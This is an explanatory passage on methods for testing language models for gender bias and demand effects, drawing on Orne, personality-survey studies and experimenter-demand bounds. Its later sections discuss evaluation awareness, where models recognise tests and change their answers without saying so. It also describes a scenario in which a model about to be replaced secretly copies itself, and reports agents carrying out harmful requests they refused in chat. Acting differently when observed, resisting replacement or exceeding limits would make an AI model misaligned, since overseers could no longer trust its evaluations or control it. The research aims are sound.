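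Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) make this argument in *From Form(s) to Meaning* and apply it to GPT-3.5. They asked the model simple factual questions and questions from four standard language tests, then had it translate the questions or rephrase them in English and answer its own versions in separate requests. When the model answered the same English questions about Olympic downhill medallists twice, 88.9% of its answers matched, but only 61.5% of its answers to its own English rephrasings matched the original answers. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, 96.0% of repeated answers matched, but only 51.2% did after translation into German.

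The model was always more consistent on questions it had answered correctly in English than on those it had got wrong. Ohmer and colleagues infer that the model had learned some of the matching correct answers separately in each language. The model also usually did better on facts about writers and companies when asked in the language of the writer's or company's country, which fits this explanation.

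Their 2023 paper reports figures for the split in an earlier version of GPT-3.5. The model judged whether two English sentences had the same meaning, then judged its own German translations of them. Its verdict stayed the same for 89% of the pairs it had judged correctly in English and for 67% of those it had judged wrongly. When it judged the English pairs twice, the figures were 99% and 98%, so its errors were not random guesses.

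The 67% also indicates that some common process probably affected both languages. The model got 24% of the German pairs wrong overall, so if its German errors had been unrelated to its English ones, it would have repeated only about 24% of its English errors, not 67%. The common process could be word matching rather than understanding. The test uses pairs with nearly the same words but often different meanings, so a model that said "yes" whenever the words overlapped would make the same mistakes in both languages.

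Another possible explanation for the lower consistency of wrong answers is that the model was less confident about those pairs, so a small change was enough to change its answer. Repeating the question would not necessarily reveal this, because the researchers set the temperature at 0.25. If a model prefers "yes" by 3 to 1 at a temperature of 1, that setting raises the odds to 81 to 1 (3⁴), making a mild preference look almost certain.

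Ohmer and colleagues accept that their method mainly provides negative evidence. Inconsistent answers count against a shared understanding across versions, but a model that had mastered each version separately could also give perfectly consistent answers.

Some verdicts on moral dilemmas are much rarer than others, even though none is agreed to be wrong. Most people would pull the lever in the trolley problem, so a model that refuses to pull it or to divert the water in the tunnel is unlikely to be repeating the popular verdict. It might be applying a rule against causing a death, or it might decline to intervene in anything that sounds dangerous. The tester can find out which by removing the person from the side track and the worker from the second tunnel. A model applying the rule should now divert both the trolley and the water, while one that avoids intervening will still refuse.

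## Measuring the effect of a perceived test

Even a model that judges Daniel's case without recalling a familiar verdict may tailor its answer to whoever seems to be asking. If the question looks like a fairness test, the model may recommend whatever seems likely to pass. Psychologists call it a demand effect when respondents change their answers because of what they think the tester expects or approves of.

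### How an experiment reveals its purpose

In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) looked for a task so pointless that volunteers would refuse to do it. His team gave each volunteer about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, took away the volunteer's watch and said to keep working. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up. Volunteers tended to carry on for hours even when a card told them to tear up each finished sheet and start another. When the team questioned them afterwards, they said it must be an endurance test or something similar. These trials were informal, with three or four people in each group.

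Orne argued that volunteers want a study to succeed, so they try to work out its hypothesis and behave in ways that support it. He called the cues that convey the hypothesis the demand characteristics of the experiment. These cues include rumours about the study, the experimenter's manner and the procedure. People who take the same test before and after a treatment, for example, can tell that the researchers expect a change.

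Showing Daniel's and Danielle's cases together is an even plainer cue, because it reveals that the test is about gender and that equal verdicts will look fair. This can affect the answer without any motive on the model's part, since developers train models towards replies that people approve of, and people readily approve of equal treatment. The norm of even-handedness also favours equal verdicts, so matching verdicts on a visible pair could come from either that norm or the training towards approval.

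Orne suspected that cues can also bias answers in the opposite direction, because people who become fully aware of what the experimenter wants may try too hard to be honest. A model that recognised a test for bias against women might likewise become harsher on men.

Demand effects are easy to confuse with the effects of a difficult task. A prompt with twenty questions is harder to answer carefully than a prompt with one, and it also gives more clues to the tester's purpose. Difficulty should make answers less accurate, more erratic or closer to an easy default, regardless of what the tester wants. A demand effect moves answers towards what the tester seems to want (or away from it, if the cue backfires).

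A tester can separate the effect of expectations from the effect of the task by keeping the task the same and changing only the expectations. Orne did this with sensory deprivation, which researchers had blamed for a range of mental disturbances. Volunteers sat for four hours in a well-lit room with a sandwich and iced water, so they experienced little deprivation. Some had signed alarming release forms and had a panic button within reach. Ten others had no button and knew that they were a control group. The groups differed on 13 of 14 measures in the direction expected from real sensory deprivation. Only six of these differences were significant, even at a lenient 10% level.

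### Personality questionnaires

*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) found that models described themselves more flatteringly when a prompt contained more questions. The researchers used a 100-item personality questionnaire that measures five traits on a five-point scale. People generally admire four of the traits. The fifth, neuroticism, is a tendency towards worry and negative moods. The researchers split the questionnaire into batches and sent each batch in a fresh context. The table gives GPT-4's average scores.

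| Trait | One question per prompt | Twenty questions per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

The average change was 1.20 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the median to about the 88th percentile of the population. The researchers also compared models at one and ten questions per prompt, where GPT-4 shifted by 1.06 standard deviations, Llama 3 by 0.98, Claude 3 Opus by 0.62 and Llama 2 by 0.18. Larger and more recent models tended to shift more.

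Difficulty probably does not explain this pattern, because a harder task should not favour admired answers. The researchers also gave GPT-4 a single question and told it that the question came from a personality survey. Its scores moved about as far as they did with five questions per prompt, even though this did not make the task harder. Reversing every statement did reduce GPT-4's average shift, from about 1.2 standard deviations to 0.54, so a habit of agreeing with statements may have contributed to the original result.

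All these models are now old. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) reports the closest test on newer ones, covering nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 invented characters with known personalities and filled in a questionnaire twice for each character, once with instructions to answer honestly and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. The second set of instructions moved the scores in the desirable direction in all 45 combinations of model and trait.

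This shows that newer models can identify which answers look good and can shift a whole profile towards them when asked to impress someone. It is not a replication of the study by Salecha and colleagues, who never gave a model that instruction, and it does not show whether newer models do the same unprompted when they recognise a questionnaire.

To keep the model from endorsing every flattering statement, Okada and colleagues also paired almost equally flattering statements about different traits and had it choose which fitted the character better. With this format, only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant, but the scores matched the assigned personalities somewhat less closely, perhaps partly because 30 pairs yield half as many answers as 60 separate statements.

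A tester could use this idea by offering two penalties for Daniel that look equally reasonable, such as a week's unpaid suspension and a final written warning, so that neither is obviously the kind or the strict answer. The drawback is that the manager wanted to know about dismissal, which is not one of the options.

### When a single case contains the cue

Presenting the two versions in separate contexts hides the comparison, but the feature that differs may still suggest a test by itself. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* with factorial surveys, in which respondents rate short descriptions that vary in several details at once. Social scientists use these surveys partly because no single detail stands out, so it is harder for people to guess what the study is about. The researchers gave four such surveys to 11 open models and to about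 500 people per survey.

In one survey, respondents imagined being a landlord and rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to invite an applicant to a viewing. People rated transgender applicants about 0.2 points lower than men who were not transgender. Four of the six models trained further to follow instructions rated transgender women 0.05 to 0.15 points higher than those men. But on a multiple-choice test in which the text did not settle the answer, models that guessed tended to follow stereotypes.

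Weeber and colleagues hypothesise that explicit words such as "trans" trigger approved behaviour that the models learned in later training, but their figures are mixed. A Mistral model without the later training favoured transgender women by 0.17 points, slightly more than the trained version did. On the multiple-choice test, where zero means no preference, the trained Mistral had a stereotyping score of 15.5 for gender identity, but four of the other five trained models scored below 2. Those four showed little hidden bias to contrast with their favourable ratings.

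Even if the hypothesis is right, the favourable ratings may also occur in real use, since a model that responds to the word "trans" in a survey will presumably respond to it in a real landlord's message too. The test is misleading only when the answer depends on a cue that real use lacks, such as a tidy paragraph that lists the applicant's gender identity, hobby and occupation.

### Asking what the test is about

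A tester can find out how obvious a test's purpose is by asking people to guess it. Orne recommended a "pre-experimental inquiry", in which people who have not taken part in the experiment are shown the material, told the procedure, and asked what the study would be trying to prove. Unlike people questioned after an experiment, they cannot infer its purpose from their own behaviour.

The same purpose check works with models. The tester shows the material to many fresh contexts, asks for no verdict, and asks what the material is probably meant to test. Some contexts contain only Daniel's case, some only Danielle's, and some both. A guess counts as correct if it names gender. Orne's advice on questioning people carries over well:

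- Begin with an open question, because "Is this about gender?" gives the answer away.
- If the reply is "I don't know", ask for a guess.
- Have the replies classified by someone who has not seen the verdicts.

Suppose the model names gender as the purpose of the test in 8 of 100 contexts that contain only Daniel's case, 12 of 100 that contain only Danielle's, and 97 of 100 that contain both. Presenting the cases together then reveals the purpose almost every time, while presenting them separately seldom does. If the figure for Danielle alone were 40, the model would suspect a gender test more often in her case than in Daniel's, which could create or hide a gap in the verdicts even with separate contexts.

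Replies such as "this tests ethical judgement" need their own category, because a model that gives them has recognised a test without identifying the critical feature. It might become more lenient or more careful in both cases, but it has no particular reason to treat Daniel and Danielle alike.

A correct guess shows that the model can work out the purpose when asked. It does not show that the model does so unasked, or that doing so affects its verdict. In one of Orne's studies, the expected effect appeared only in participants who could state the hypothesis. A tester with many pairs of scenarios can look for a similar link by checking whether the gap is smaller where correct guesses are more common. Salecha and colleagues made a similar comparison, showing models five random items from a personality survey and asking where they came from. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source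 more than 90% of the time, PaLM 2 55% and GPT-3.5 45%. Models that were better at this seemed to shift their scores more, although five models are too few to establish a trend.

### Putting bounds on the effect

Economists often give each participant only one version of a task, so that participants cannot guess the hypothesis by comparing versions, but they can rarely be sure that this has worked. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) propose making the demand explicit by adding a sentence to the ordinary instructions that asks some participants for more of the behaviour and others for less. If these requests are stronger than any hint already in the task, behaviour without a demand effect must lie between the two results.

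For a paired hypothetical, let a and b be the rates at which the model would dismiss Daniel and Danielle if it had no view about what the tester wanted. Let d_A and d_B be the amounts by which hints in each case change those rates. The tester observes

(a + d_A) − (b + d_B) = (a − b) + (d_A − d_B).

A demand effect distorts the gap between the two rates only if it is larger in one case than in the other, because equal shifts cancel out. The tester cannot observe d_A or d_B, but can add a sentence to each prompt such as "We expect that advisers who read this will recommend dismissal more often than they normally would", or the same sentence with "less often". The tester runs each version in its own fresh contexts. The dismissal rates below are invented.

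| Case | Request for fewer dismissals | No request | Request for more dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (Daniel) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| B (Danielle) | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

Given these ranges, the gap between Daniel's rate and Danielle's is at least 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05 and at most 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45. The ordinary prompts gave a gap of 0.28, and the model is harsher on Daniel even if the gap is only 0.05.

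These limits ignore sampling error. With 100 replies per version, the lower limit of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.07, so the true limit could easily be below zero. The tester would need about 800 replies per version for 0.05 to be two standard errors above zero.

De Quidt and colleagues also consider comparing versions that contain the same explicit request, because the request might outweigh any difference between the hints. Here the difference is 0.25 with either request (0.70 − 0.45 and 0.50 − 0.25). This comparison needs stronger assumptions than the limits do, since the model must end up with the same view of the tester's wishes in both versions.

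The method assumes, among other things, that asking for more dismissals never produces fewer, and vice versa. This held on average for people, but the tests that added "right?" to a suggestion showed that models are less certain to comply. The tester can check the assumption by seeing whether the dismissal rate without a request falls between the rates when more and fewer dismissals are requested.

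The explicit request must also outweigh the hint it opposes. De Quidt and colleagues describe this with a simple model of belief. Suppose a hint in the case suggests that the tester wants more dismissals, and the respondent gives it a weight p between 0 and 1. The added sentence asks for fewer and gets a weight q. The respondent's belief about the tester's wishes, on a scale from −1 (certainly fewer) to 1 (certainly more), is then

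(p − q) / (1 − pq).

With p = 0.3 and q = 0.5, the result is −0.24, so the request is strong enough and the resulting rate is a valid lower limit. If q is 0.2 instead, the result is 0.11, so the respondent still leans towards more dismissals and the supposed lower limit may be above the true rate. Nobody observes p, so we have to judge whether a request is strong enough.

Finally, the sentence must not change the case. If a model treats "we expect more dismissals" as information about the shop's policy on theft, its answer is about a different case, and the true rate may lie outside the limits.

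De Quidt and colleagues tested the method on 11 standard tasks with about 19,000 participants. When they told some people that they expected them to do more and others that they expected them to do less, behaviour differed between the two groups by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. The difference was 0.6 standard deviations when they told people that they would "do us a favor" by doing more or less. In a task that measured whether people worked harder for pay, the gap between the upper and lower limits under the milder wording was about 11% of the estimated effect of pay. The limits excluded zero even under the stronger wording.

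Language models may be far more responsive, because developers train them to follow instructions. Suppose a model dismisses Daniel in 5% of replies when the prompt asks for fewer dismissals and 98% when it asks for more, while the figures for Danielle are 2% and 95%. The gap between Daniel and Danielle could then be anything from −0.90 to 0.96. This wide range shows only that the model follows instructions, which the tester already knew, and not that hints in the original scenarios had a large effect. The nine models in the study by Okada and colleagues would probably give similarly wide limits, since a request to make a good impression shifted every trait.

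Milder wording narrows the limits but increases the risk that the request is too weak. One compromise is to try requests of several strengths and report the limits for each, so readers can judge how strong a hint the scenario could contain.

### Hiding the test

A tester can also try to make the purpose harder to guess. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) lists reducing demand effects among the principles that experiments on models should borrow from experiments on people. Researchers who study people often surround the important question with unrelated ones. In a test of a model, the manager's message might also ask about opening hours, a late delivery and the holiday rota. The message would mention only Daniel, and a second context would contain the same message with Danielle's name in place of his.

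Filler questions can change the answer, and they can fail to hide the test's purpose. The extra items in the personality study made its purpose clearer because they all came from the same questionnaire. Three workplace ethics questions would do much the same for Daniel's case. The tester should therefore use identical fillers for both employees and repeat the purpose check with the fillers in place. If gender comes up as often as before, the fillers are adding noise without hiding the purpose.

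Placing the case inside a realistic task usually hides the test better. The tester can give the model a week of shop emails, one of which reports the missing 50 dollars, and ask it to draft the manager's replies. The model then has to decide what to do about Daniel as one of several decisions, without being offered a choice between "dismiss" and "warn".

A realistic task is also harder. If the gap between Daniel and Danielle disappears in the emails, the model may have stopped reacting to a test, but it may also have overlooked the theft or the employee's name. To check whether it noticed these details, the tester can copy the context after the replies are complete and ask the model, in the copy, who took the money and how much. If the model answers wrongly, its reply in that context provides little evidence about the effect of gender. The tester can also shorten the emails to see whether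 the gap returns when there is less to read.

### From answers to actions

A growing share of models work as agents, with software around them that supplies information, gives them tools and turns their output into actions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that answers to short hypothetical scenarios are unlikely to represent what an agent built on the same model would do. They identify four differences:

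- A questionnaire states the relevant facts in a few sentences, while an agent has to find them among documents, messages and files.
- A questionnaire usually offers a few ready-made answers, while an agent composes its own course of action from many small steps.
- A questionnaire usually ends after one reply, while an agent sees the results of each action and responds to them.
- An agent's software may add plans, memory and prompts for reasoning, all of which affect what the model produces.

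They illustrate the contrast with a model that is about to be replaced by a newer version. The questionnaire states this and asks whether the model would secretly copy itself. An agent would have to infer it from one cheerful email about an upgrade, in a workspace full of unrelated material such as lunch plans and a fire safety policy.

The most direct evidence that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite compares the same model in chat and as an agent. Models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents. In another experiment, training on human feedback made a badly behaved model act well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Evidence that tools raise a model's accuracy is less relevant, because it shows that agents can do more, not that they would judge an employee differently. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that their case is preliminary and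 the question is open. Lin lists a similar gap among the threats to psychological research on models, giving the example of a model that scores high on conscientiousness but shows no matching pattern in how it completes tasks.

The argument is weaker when a manager asks a chatbot for advice, because the written reply is the behaviour that matters. The tester still has to assume that the chatbot treats real managers' messages the same way as invented scenarios. For an agent that handles personnel matters, though, a verdict on a two-sentence story is a poor substitute for watching what the agent does. The tester could build two copies of a shop's records that differ only in the employee's name, run the agent many times on each, and compare how often it drafts a dismissal letter. These runs will probably vary more than single replies, since a small early difference, such as which file the agent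 opens first, can affect everything that follows.

### Awareness that a model does not mention

Realistic tasks help only if the model does not recognise them as tests. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, whether or not the model states it. The simplest check is to read the model's reasoning and reply for remarks such as "this looks like a test".

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined both what six models wrote and their internal activations. The researchers collected 3,000 written samples from each model, and a judge scored each sample 0 for no sign of evaluation awareness, 1 for weak or ambiguous signs, 2 for an explicit statement, or 3 if the model strategically adapted its behaviour. The researchers also trained probes on the activations to distinguish test prompts from prompts in ordinary use. The best probe for each model had an AUROC above 0.7,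 which means it had a more than 70% chance of ranking a randomly chosen test prompt above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe would have an AUROC of 1.

Random probes did not separate test prompts from ordinary ones, so the result is not a general property of activations. But test prompts may also be tidier or more dramatic, and a probe could detect that style even if the model infers nothing from it. Probes trained to find truth made a similar mistake when they separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. Even a successful probe does not show that the model's answer depends on the information the probe detects.

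The absence of any remark about a test is even weaker evidence. A model that answers "dismiss" in one word has no room to comment. Longer replies may also omit it, because a model need not write down everything that influences its answer. Orne found a similar silence in human experiments, which he called a "pact of ignorance". Volunteers know that admitting they have guessed the hypothesis may disqualify their results, and experimenters don't want to lose the data, so neither side pursues the question.

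*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) aims to build a model organism, which is a model that researchers give a particular trait in order to study it. The model is meant to put a certain marker in its visible reply whenever it believes it is being tested, and only then, without ever mentioning the test in words. The marker has no existing link with testing, so a judge who reads the reply has no reason to take it as a sign of awareness. Researchers who know what the marker means can use it to check whether other detection methods work. A model built this way cannot show how often ordinary models recognise a test and say nothing.

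A tester who cannot inspect activations can still measure the effect of awareness by telling the model about the test, as Salecha and colleagues did when they told GPT-4 that a question came from a survey. The tester would state in both Daniel's and Danielle's prompts that the case is part of an evaluation, then compare the resulting gap with the gap from the ordinary prompts. If the gap fell from 28 points to 5, awareness of a test would evidently make the model more even-handed, and managers with real employees might see a gap of 28 points or more. If it stayed at 28, awareness might make no difference, or the model might already have recognised the test from the ordinary prompts.
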